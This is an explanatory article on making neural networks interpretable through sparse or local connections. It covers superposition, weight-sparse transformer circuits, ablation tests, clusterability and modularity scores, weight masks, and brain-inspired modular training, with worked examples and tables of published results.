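# Training neural networks with sparse or local connections to obtain small, separable circuits

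## Basic ideas of sparse weights, sparse activations and circuits

Training with sparse or local connections is a way to build neural networks whose inner workings people can follow. An ordinary network links almost every unit in one layer to almost every unit in the next, and nearly all of those links have a nonzero strength after training. Researchers in this area restrict the links during training. Some force most of them to zero, some penalize long ones, and some encourage them to form clusters. They want each behaviour of the finished network to depend on a small set of parts, separate enough from the rest to study alone. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

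### The parts of a network

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Much of the confusion around the word "sparse" comes from mixing up weights and activations.

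Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector passes from layer to layer, and one coordinate of it is a residual channel. Each layer contains an attention block and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it:

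h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After any layer, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers say that blocks "read from" and "write to" the residual channels.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads, and each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, turns the match scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. One coordinate of a query, key or value is an attention channel. The MLP works on each token separately. Its neurons read the residual channels, apply f, and write the results back.

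### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to understand such a network is to find what each neuron responds to, then read the weights between neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Zoom In*. They found neurons that detect curves and get their input mainly from earlier neurons that detect lines and simpler curves. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they searched for the images that excite it most, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no property that these share.

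A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Polysemantic neurons seem to be the normal case in language models. Geva and colleagues, cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Polysemanticity also makes the weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

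The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading features over shared units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed superposition in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. They varied how often each feature was present. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

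The pentagon example shows why superposition works best when features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If a single feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes the 0.31, so only the active feature remains. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network would indicate the wrong feature. This kind of error is called interference, and it does little harm only if features rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features suit superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner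 directions.

In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a wide layer can represent many features with little interference. This led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes the polysemantic model as a compressed version of an imagined larger network in which each neuron stands for one concept. If this is right, training something closer to the larger network directly is an appealing option.

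This picture may be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that finding polysemantic neurons does not prove it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed mathematically that the random starting values of the weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Adding neurons will not, on its own, remove polysemanticity that arises this way.

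### Nodes, edges and the case for few connections

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, consisting of features and the weighted links between them. Later studies divide the network more or less finely. Many treat whole attention heads or MLP blocks as nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses the finest division. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read or write of a residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A circuit is then a set of nodes and edges that suffices for one behaviour of the model. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

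Small circuits are hard to find in a dense model because the model can spread a concept over many channels at no disadvantage. Every neuron has a weight to every channel, so it can read a concept spread over fifty channels as easily as a concept in one. A neuron limited to a handful of nonzero weights cannot read all fifty. The hope behind weight sparsity is that training will then favour solutions that keep a concept in one or two channels. Gao and colleagues reason similarly that giving each neuron few connections discourages the model from distributing a concept over many channels, or from using more neurons for it than it needs. Circuits should then be small, and circuits for different tasks should share few parts (a property called functional modularity, as opposed to structural modularity, which concerns the weight graph alone).

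Limiting the number of nonzero weights also makes it reasonable to ask what a single residual channel means. In an ordinary transformer, individual channels have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole residual vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different channels. Rotating a sparse weight matrix generally fills in its zeros, so the limit on nonzero weights singles out particular channels.

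The limit discourages spreading a concept across many channels, but a channel can still carry two concepts that seldom occur together. Only experiments can show whether the limit is enough to produce units that each carry one concept.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights leaves far fewer routes through each neuron. Most of the experiments by Gao and colleagues used a residual vector of 2,048 channels. In a dense model of that width, one MLP neuron reads from all 2,048 channels and writes to all 2,048, which makes about 4.2 million routes from an input channel through the neuron to an output channel. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, as in their sparsest models, the average neuron reads from about two channels and writes to about two, which makes about four routes.

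The gap widens as one traces further back. Suppose that each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and ignore attention.

| | Dense model | One weight in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that one neuron reads | 2,048 | about 2 |
| Neurons in an earlier MLP that write to one channel | 8,192 | about 8 |
| Routes back to neurons one MLP earlier | about 17 million | about 17 |
| Routes back to neurons two MLPs earlier | about 280 trillion | about 280 |

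Each step from one neuron to the next crosses two weights, so cutting the number of nonzero weights by a factor of a thousand cuts the number of routes per step by a factor of a million. The averages are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues actually kept at least four nonzero weights per neuron, to reduce the chance of neurons going dead. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes a few dozen connections per neuron.

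We can understand some parts of a dense network by following the large weights and ignoring the small ones. But even the curve detectors in InceptionV1 have a long tail of smaller connections, and a thousand weights of 0.01 can together have more effect than a single weight of 1.

Sparse weights reduce a model's capacity at a given width. A 2,048-by-2,048 matrix that keeps only one entry in a thousand has about 4,200 nonzero weights, as many as a full 65-by-65 matrix. A sparse model therefore has to be far wider than a dense one to have the same number of nonzero weights.

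### Four things called sparse

| What is sparse | What is zero or unused | What can stay dense |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most entries of the weight matrices, on every input | The activations |
| Activations | Most units on any one input, with a different set active each time | The weights |
| Attention links | Most links between token positions | The weights that compute the links |
| Mixture of experts | Whole groups of neurons (experts) that a router skips for a given token | The weights inside every expert |

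Only weight sparsity permanently removes connections. A network with sparse activations may have only a few neurons active at a time, but each can still be connected to every neuron in the neighboring layers. A mixture of experts uses little computation per token, but Gao and colleagues class it as weight-dense because almost all its weights are nonzero. Sparse attention makes it easier to see which earlier words a head draws on, but it does not show how many channels the head reads at each word.

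Sparse weights and sparse activations can also occur together. The sparse-weight models that Gao and colleagues trained also have mildly sparse activations, with about one in four nonzero at each node location, so results from those models do not isolate the effect of sparse weights.

Researchers have a few standard ways to push weights or activations to zero. The L0 of a list of numbers is the count of its nonzero entries, and the L1 is the sum of their absolute values. The lists (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and (1.6, 1.6, 0, 0) both have an L1 of 3.2, but their L0s are three and two. Researchers usually care about L0, but it fails as a training penalty because training works by following slopes, and the count stays the same when a nonzero weight changes slightly. L1 does have a slope, so people often use it as a substitute, but it shrinks every nonzero value, including the large and useful ones.

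Top-k selection avoids both problems by keeping the k largest entries and setting the others to zero, which fixes the L0 directly. Gao and colleagues applied it to the weights after each training step. On a toy language task, they compared it with Louizos and colleagues' smoothed version of L0, which does have a usable slope. The smoothed version gave slightly higher loss (a worse fit to the text) at every level of sparsity.

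A rival approach uses the same tools but leaves the dense model unchanged and looks for better units in its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This makes the activations easier to label but doesn't untangle the model's own connections. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it imitates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at a single point.

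### Testing a circuit

It is easy to pick out a subgraph and invent an explanation for it, so a proposed circuit needs to be tested. The usual test is ablation, which means switching nodes off and measuring how the model's performance changes. A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is switched off. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

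The result of turning a node off depends on what value replaces its activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This can mislead when a node sits near 5 on every input, because the node carries no information about the input, but later layers rely on the 5 as a constant and break without it. Mean ablation instead fixes the node at its average value, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation. However, that average can be a value that later layers never receive in normal operation. For example, a node that takes the value 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote may average near 0. Gao and colleagues, who use mean ablation, acknowledge that it is a weaker test than replacing a node's activation with values drawn from ordinary text, which was much harder for their circuits to pass in early trials.

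Circuit pruning finds a circuit by searching for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task when all other nodes are mean-ablated. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. "Pruning" more traditionally refers to weight pruning, which permanently deletes weights from a trained model, usually to make it smaller or faster. A heavily weight-pruned model may still need many nodes for each task, so a low weight count does not guarantee small circuits.

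## Measuring how modular a network is

A network is structurally modular if its weights form groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. It is functionally modular if different tasks depend on different parts of the network. Most people who restrict connections want functional modularity, but structural modularity is easier to measure because it can be computed from the weights alone. Much of the early work therefore measured structural modularity and then asked whether it predicted functional modularity.

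### Splitting a network into clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each edge between neurons in adjacent layers is weighted by the absolute value of the network's weight between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter). The graph omits the biases, the signs of the weights and the direction of information flow. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes that most researchers ignore direction for simplicity.

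Write A_ij for the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. A node's degree, d_i, is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a group X, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a split into k groups is

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, X̄_k)/vol(X_k)

A low n-cut means that little of the groups' connection weight crosses between them. For example, four nodes might form a chain in which edges a–b and c–d have weight 1 and edge b–c has weight 0.1. The degrees are then 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1. If we split the chain into {a, b} and {c, d}, only the weak edge crosses, each group has volume 2.1, and the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1 ≈ 0.095. If we split it into {a, c} and {b, d}, every edge crosses and the n-cut is 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 = 2, the highest possible value for two groups.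 Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it, which is about 5% for the first split and 100% for the second.

Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and compute L = D − A, then L_norm = D⁻¹L.
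2. Find the k eigenvectors of L_norm with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, so together they give each node k coordinates.
3. Group nodes whose coordinates are close together, using the standard k-means algorithm.

For the four-node chain, the first eigenvector is constant, so it can't separate the nodes. The second assigns the nodes a to d the values 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1, which groups a with b and c with d. Its eigenvalue is about 0.091, just below the n-cut of the best split. Small eigenvalues generally correspond to clean splits, so a training penalty on eigenvalues can push a network to form clusters.

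### Why shuffled weights are needed as a control

A low n-cut does not show that training organized the network. Any unevenness in the weights makes a graph easier to split, and setting most of them to zero makes them very uneven. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, from which the networks learned nothing. Removing 90% of the weights still lowered the average n-cut (for 12 clusters) from 10.29 to 9.34.

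Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the number of zeros and the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They clustered the copies in the same way as the originals. The shuffled copies of the random-label networks had an average n-cut of 9.33, so the whole drop came from having fewer weights. They call a low n-cut *absolute* clusterability, and an n-cut lower than that of the shuffled copies *relative* clusterability.

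Filan and colleagues ran their main experiments on small image classifiers, using the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They trained some networks with an L1 penalty on the weights, some with an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares), and others with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They measured clusterability before and after pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero. The table gives some of the results, with 12 clusters and 50 shuffles per network.

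| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with L1 penalty instead | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (larger convolutional), CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
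| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Fully connected networks were reliably more modular than their shuffles unless they were trained with an L1 or L2 penalty. Convolutional networks mostly were not, though the VGG networks were when trained with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also tested six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, and each was more modular than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles.

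These differences are statistically clear but often small. An n-cut of 8.88 with 12 clusters means that, on average, 74% of a cluster's connection weight leads outside it, compared with about 77% in the shuffled copies and 86% in a network before training. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet classifiers, the n-cut was 4.13, compared with 4.19 for its shuffled copies. The group's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

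The L1 row counts against the idea that a simple sparsity penalty will produce modules, since those networks were far less clusterable than their shuffles. However, the shuffles' very low n-cuts may partly be an artefact. Filan and colleagues sometimes got near-zero n-cuts from networks with an L2 penalty because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks until this stopped happening. Shuffling a network with very few large weights could also leave some neurons almost disconnected.

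The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, which can also affect the result. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with two clusters, none of their 40 pruned networks scored as more modular than its shuffles. The 2020 paper, which used four clusters and 320 shuffles, also found an exception among fully connected networks. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one scored as more modular than all its shuffles, and five scored as less modular than all of theirs.

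Filan and colleagues did find that clusterability is connected to learning. When they cut the random-label dataset to 3,000 images, all ten networks without dropout memorized it, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions (8.75 against 9.15 on average, where lower is more clusterable). This is good evidence that clusters come with fitting the data and do not arise from the training algorithm alone. It also makes clusters harder to interpret, because random labels contain no meaningful subtasks. A network can therefore be more clusterable than its shuffled versions even if its clusters don't match any subtasks a person would recognize.

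Tasks with natural parts gave mixed results. In one task, each image showed two digits side by side and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the halves separately before combining them. These networks were more modular than their shuffled versions by a wider margin than networks trained on images whose two digits always matched (0.72 against 0.11 after pruning). But when Filan and colleagues mixed digit images with images of vertical lines, expecting separate clusters for each kind, the n-cut was between the values for the two datasets alone.

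### The score Q and what counts as similar

Network scientists more often use the modularity score Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced. If c_i is the group of node i and 2m is the sum of all degrees, then

Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij (A_ij − d_i d_j/2m) δ(c_i, c_j)

where δ is 1 if the two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise. The term d_i d_j/2m is the weight we would expect between i and j if connections were random but every node kept its degree. Q is therefore the share of connection weight that falls inside groups, minus the share expected by chance. In the four-node chain, {a, b} and {c, d} give 2/2.1 − 0.5 ≈ 0.45, while {a, c} and {b, d} give −0.5. Putting all the nodes in one group always gives zero. For g groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g.

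Algorithms that maximize Q choose the number of groups themselves, which avoids one of the problems with n-cut. A control is still needed despite the chance term, because an algorithm that searches through many possible splits will find one with a positive Q even in a random graph.

Q can also be computed on graphs whose edges are not weights. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) connects hidden units by how similar their functions are, and defines similarity in two ways. Units are similar *upstream* if they respond alike to inputs, as measured, for example, by the covariance of their activations over the test images. They are similar *downstream* if they affect the output in related ways. One measure of this is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both activations, ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j, which shows how much one unit's effect on the loss depends on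 the other unit. For example, two units that both respond to a stroke at the top of a digit would be similar upstream, but dissimilar downstream if one mainly changes the score for "7" and the other the score for "5".

Lange and colleagues applied two upstream and two downstream measures, each in a raw and a normalized version, to 249 small networks trained on MNIST. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so training cannot explain all of it. A claim that a layer has modules therefore depends heavily on whether we define a unit's function by what drives it or by what it does.

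Their results also cast doubt on whether high scores are a good goal. Dropout raised Q the most, with hardly any change in the number of clusters, while an L1 penalty on the weights had a surprisingly weak effect. Lange and colleagues had expected the L1 penalty to raise Q and dropout to lower it by spreading functions over many units. Instead, dropout had made the units within a cluster behave like near-copies of one another, and a group of near-copies scores well on these measures without being a module in the engineering sense. They suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in the experiments by Filan and colleagues.

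### Removing clusters and masking weights

The most direct way to test whether a cluster has a function is to ablate it, which researchers in this area call lesioning. The 2020 paper did this with a pruned Fashion-MNIST network trained with dropout and split into ten clusters. The researchers removed the part of each cluster in a single layer. They counted that part as important if it made up at least 5% of the layer and if removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size. Some parts met these criteria, but many were too small or had little effect.

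In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the test to networks as large as ImageNet classifiers, comparing each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of neurons from that layer. They found that more clusters were highly important than would be expected by chance, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. In one set of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing a typical cluster did about half as much damage as removing a random group.

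Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster do related work. They generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible, and did the same for random groups of neurons. The clusters generally responded more strongly to their images than the random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related features. But removing a cluster tended to spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group did, so the clusters did not specialize in particular classes.

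Redundancy could account for some of these results. If the units in a cluster are near-copies of each other, lesioning the cluster removes all the copies, whereas lesioning a random group leaves some intact. A single image would also excite all the copies. Comparing lesioned clusters with lesioned random groups therefore cannot easily distinguish redundancy from a real division of labour.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that each subtask needs, instead of starting from clusters. They froze a trained network and gave every weight a learnable probability of being kept. They trained these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights, and then rounded them to get a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Inverting the mask removes the weights that the subtask needed. If the network then fails at that subtask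 but can still do another, the two subtasks depend on largely separate weights.

In one experiment, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. With only the weights selected for a + b, a feedforward network got 100% of those sums right and 1% of the c + d sums, which is chance level. With only the remaining weights, it got 20% of the a + b sums and 94% of the c + d sums. The network had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different functions but do not reuse the same weights when a function recurs. Sharing depended mostly on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs, not on whether they needed the same operation. Separate weights therefore don't guarantee a simple explanation, because someone may have to work out the same operation several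 times.

They also found weights that mattered almost exclusively for one class in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Removing those for "airplane" made the network mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found no such class specialization in clusters of neurons. They studied different networks, but both results could also hold for the same network, because two functions can use different weights of the same neuron, and any method that assigns whole neurons to clusters will miss that separation.

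Masks also have a weakness, because the weights they identify *can* do a task but may not be the ones the network normally uses for it. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that mask training can find subnetworks that perform well even among random, untrained weights. Before relying on their own masks, they checked that the masks worked much better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

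### How much structure it takes to separate functions

Béna and Goodman built the structure in, which let them vary it directly. They joined two groups of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside, and gave each group its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. To do this, each group needs to tell the other only whether its own digit is odd or even, a single bit, so the groups had every opportunity to specialize. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist, the structural score is

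Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

This runs from 0 when every connection exists to ½ when none does.

To measure function, Béna and Goodman asked how much more each group had to do with its own digit than with the other one. They used three tests:

- They retrained only the output weights of each group, behind a bottleneck of five neurons, to see which digit it could identify.
- They trained a mask for each digit and counted how many of the selected weights lay in each group.
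- They measured how similar a group's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

Specialization increased on all three tests as the connections became sparser, but far from proportionally. On the bottleneck and activity tests, it began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction and a Q above 0.49. On the mask test, it rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could show almost no specialization, even though its wiring looks strongly modular.

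The network was tiny and its task was chosen to be separable, so the thresholds will not carry over to other models. Still, the result shows that functions can stay mixed in a network whose wiring is clearly divided. Pruned vision transformers have a related problem, because their weights are more modular but their circuits are no smaller.

### Recent measurements in language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied these methods to language models, usually by building graphs of how components interact on real text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links attention heads in GPT-2 by the communication channels it identifies between them. The largest connected part of the graph contains 133 of the 144 heads and splits into five communities, with a Q of 0.283. Across ten runs of the clustering algorithm, the five induction heads (which help the model continue a sequence it has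 seen earlier in the text) always fell in the same community. Other heads were grouped less consistently, and agreement between the first run and the others averaged 0.84, where 1 means identical groupings.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) reports extensive interaction between communities in all three language models it examines.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested function most extensively, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary dense model. For each text, they estimated every MLP neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the token's log-probability with respect to that activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer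 and linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the linked neurons into candidate communities of up to 128.

Shilov and colleagues used zero ablation on new text to test whether each community was necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. For sufficiency, they removed only the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except a few that are active on almost every input. They also required that removing the community together with those other neurons seriously damaged the prediction, since otherwise the layers would not have mattered to it.

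One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing it changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, where 0 means identical). Keeping only those six neurons and four always-active ones, out of 86,016 in the six layers, changed it by 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, so they seem to support the same outcome redundantly, and a test that removes one neuron at a time would have missed them.

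By this standard, communities explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of the new texts, and the contribution of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. The explanations are partial because the attention blocks and the MLPs in all other layers kept working normally. The test is also fairly lenient, because only one of the many combinations of a community's layers has to pass. Even so, the results show that an ordinary dense model contains some small, reusable groups of neurons with identifiable functions, although the method found none for about 90% of the texts.

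## Penalizing long connections in brain-inspired modular training

The studies in the previous section mostly measured whatever modularity training happened to produce. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) is a method for increasing modularity by penalizing long connections more than short ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced it in *Seeing Is Believing*, motivated by a difference between brains and artificial networks. In a brain, a longer connection takes more energy and space and delays the signal. But in an ordinary artificial network, one can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, without changing the loss or the usual penalties, so training doesn't favor placing neurons that work together close to each other.

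### The cost of a connection

BIMT gives every neuron a position on a flat sheet. Each layer is a row, with its neurons evenly spaced across a width A, and neighbouring rows are a distance y* apart. If x_ij is the horizontal position of neuron j in layer i, then the weight w_ijk, which joins neuron j in layer i − 1 to neuron k in layer i, has the length

d_ijk = |x_(i−1)j − x_ik| + y*

The full loss is the prediction error plus a price for every weight and every bias b_ij:

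ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d_ijk |w_ijk| + Σ y* |b_ij|)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When A is zero, every connection has the same length and the penalty is ordinary L1. A larger A penalizes long connections more than short ones, which makes this a locality penalty. In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and y* was 0.1, so the penalty per unit of weight was about 21 times as large for the longest connections as for the shortest.

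### Why neurons have to swap places

Minimizing the loss alone leaves some long connections in place. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 0.5 that spans a distance of 3, which adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the penalty. Another neuron in the same layer has all its weights at zero and lies at a distance of 1 from the same source. Swapping the two neurons' positions, along with their weights, reduces the penalty for that connection to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the network still computes the same function.

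Gradient descent can't make this move, because it changes weights in small steps and never changes neurons' positions. It would have to build up the idle neuron's weights gradually while shrinking the other neuron's. But the idle neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, so changing either one alone doesn't affect the network's output, and the output error has zero gradient with respect to both.

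Even if the transfer got started, the cost would rise before it fell. Suppose that both neurons are ReLUs without biases, and that the working neuron also has an outgoing weight of 0.5 whose length would fall from 3 to 1. The neuron's effect depends on the product of its two weights. If a fraction t of that product has moved to the nearer neuron, and each neuron splits its share equally between its two weights, the total cost is

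3√(1 − t) + √t

The penalty is 3 at the start and 1 at the end, but it rises to 3.16 when a tenth of the work has moved and stays above 3 until 36% has moved. A swap moves all the work in one step, which avoids this increase.

Trying every possible order of the neurons would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues used a shortcut every 200 training steps:

1. Score each neuron by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
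2. Pick the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer (k was 6 or 30).
3. For each of them, calculate how the total connection cost would change if it traded places with each other neuron in its layer.
4. Make the trade that lowers the cost most, if any does.

Liu and colleagues compared the components of BIMT on a small task, computing x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. With full BIMT, which uses both the locality penalty and swaps, the network formed two clear parallel modules. Its error was lower than with L1 alone, though higher than with no penalty. They then deleted the smallest weights to see how many the network needed. The locality penalty without swaps did as well on this test as full BIMT, and both beat L1 alone, so on this task swaps made the wiring tidier but weren't needed to make it compact.

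### What appeared in the trained networks

The table gives averages over five training runs, with Q, the modularity score from the previous section, in the last column.

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 alone | BIMT | Q (no penalty / L1 / BIMT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with separate inputs | Error | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 / 0.51 / 0.58 |
| Formulas with shared parts | Error | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 / 0.46 / 0.54 |
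| Formula with an intermediate step | Error | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.39 |
| Two Moon classification | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.34 |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 / 0.44 / 0.54 |
| Permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 / 0.37 / 0.63 |
| In-context regression (transformer) | Error | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.16 |
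| MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.24 |

In the first formula task, the two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, share no inputs, and the network split into two separate parts. In the second, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one hidden layer ended up with only three active neurons, one for each square. The third formula was √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one layer had a single active neuron that closely tracked the sum under the root.

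These networks were small enough to write out as formulas. In the first task, the squaring part amounts to

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. At x = 1 this gives 0.98, but at x = −1 it gives only 0.83, so the network has learned a rough version of squaring. BIMT's errors on the second and third tasks were about 7 and 11 times those of networks with no penalty, while L1 alone raised the error by at most half. All of these errors are small in absolute terms.

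The Two Moon task is to separate two interlocking crescents of points. BIMT left six useful hidden neurons. When Liu and colleagues set each remaining weight to zero, one at a time, every deletion caused some points to be misclassified. For MNIST, they arranged each layer as a grid in three-dimensional space. The trained network did not use the blank pixels around the edge, and neuron swaps moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike.

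For addition modulo 59, the network received two numbers and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. It formed three parallel modules. In two of them, the representations of the 59 numbers lay on a circle, which suits arithmetic that wraps around. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. The steep drop suggests that each module supplies partial evidence, which the network adds up to get the answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the other two would still get it right after one was removed. Although the modules are wired separately, the network's answers can't be explained from one module alone.

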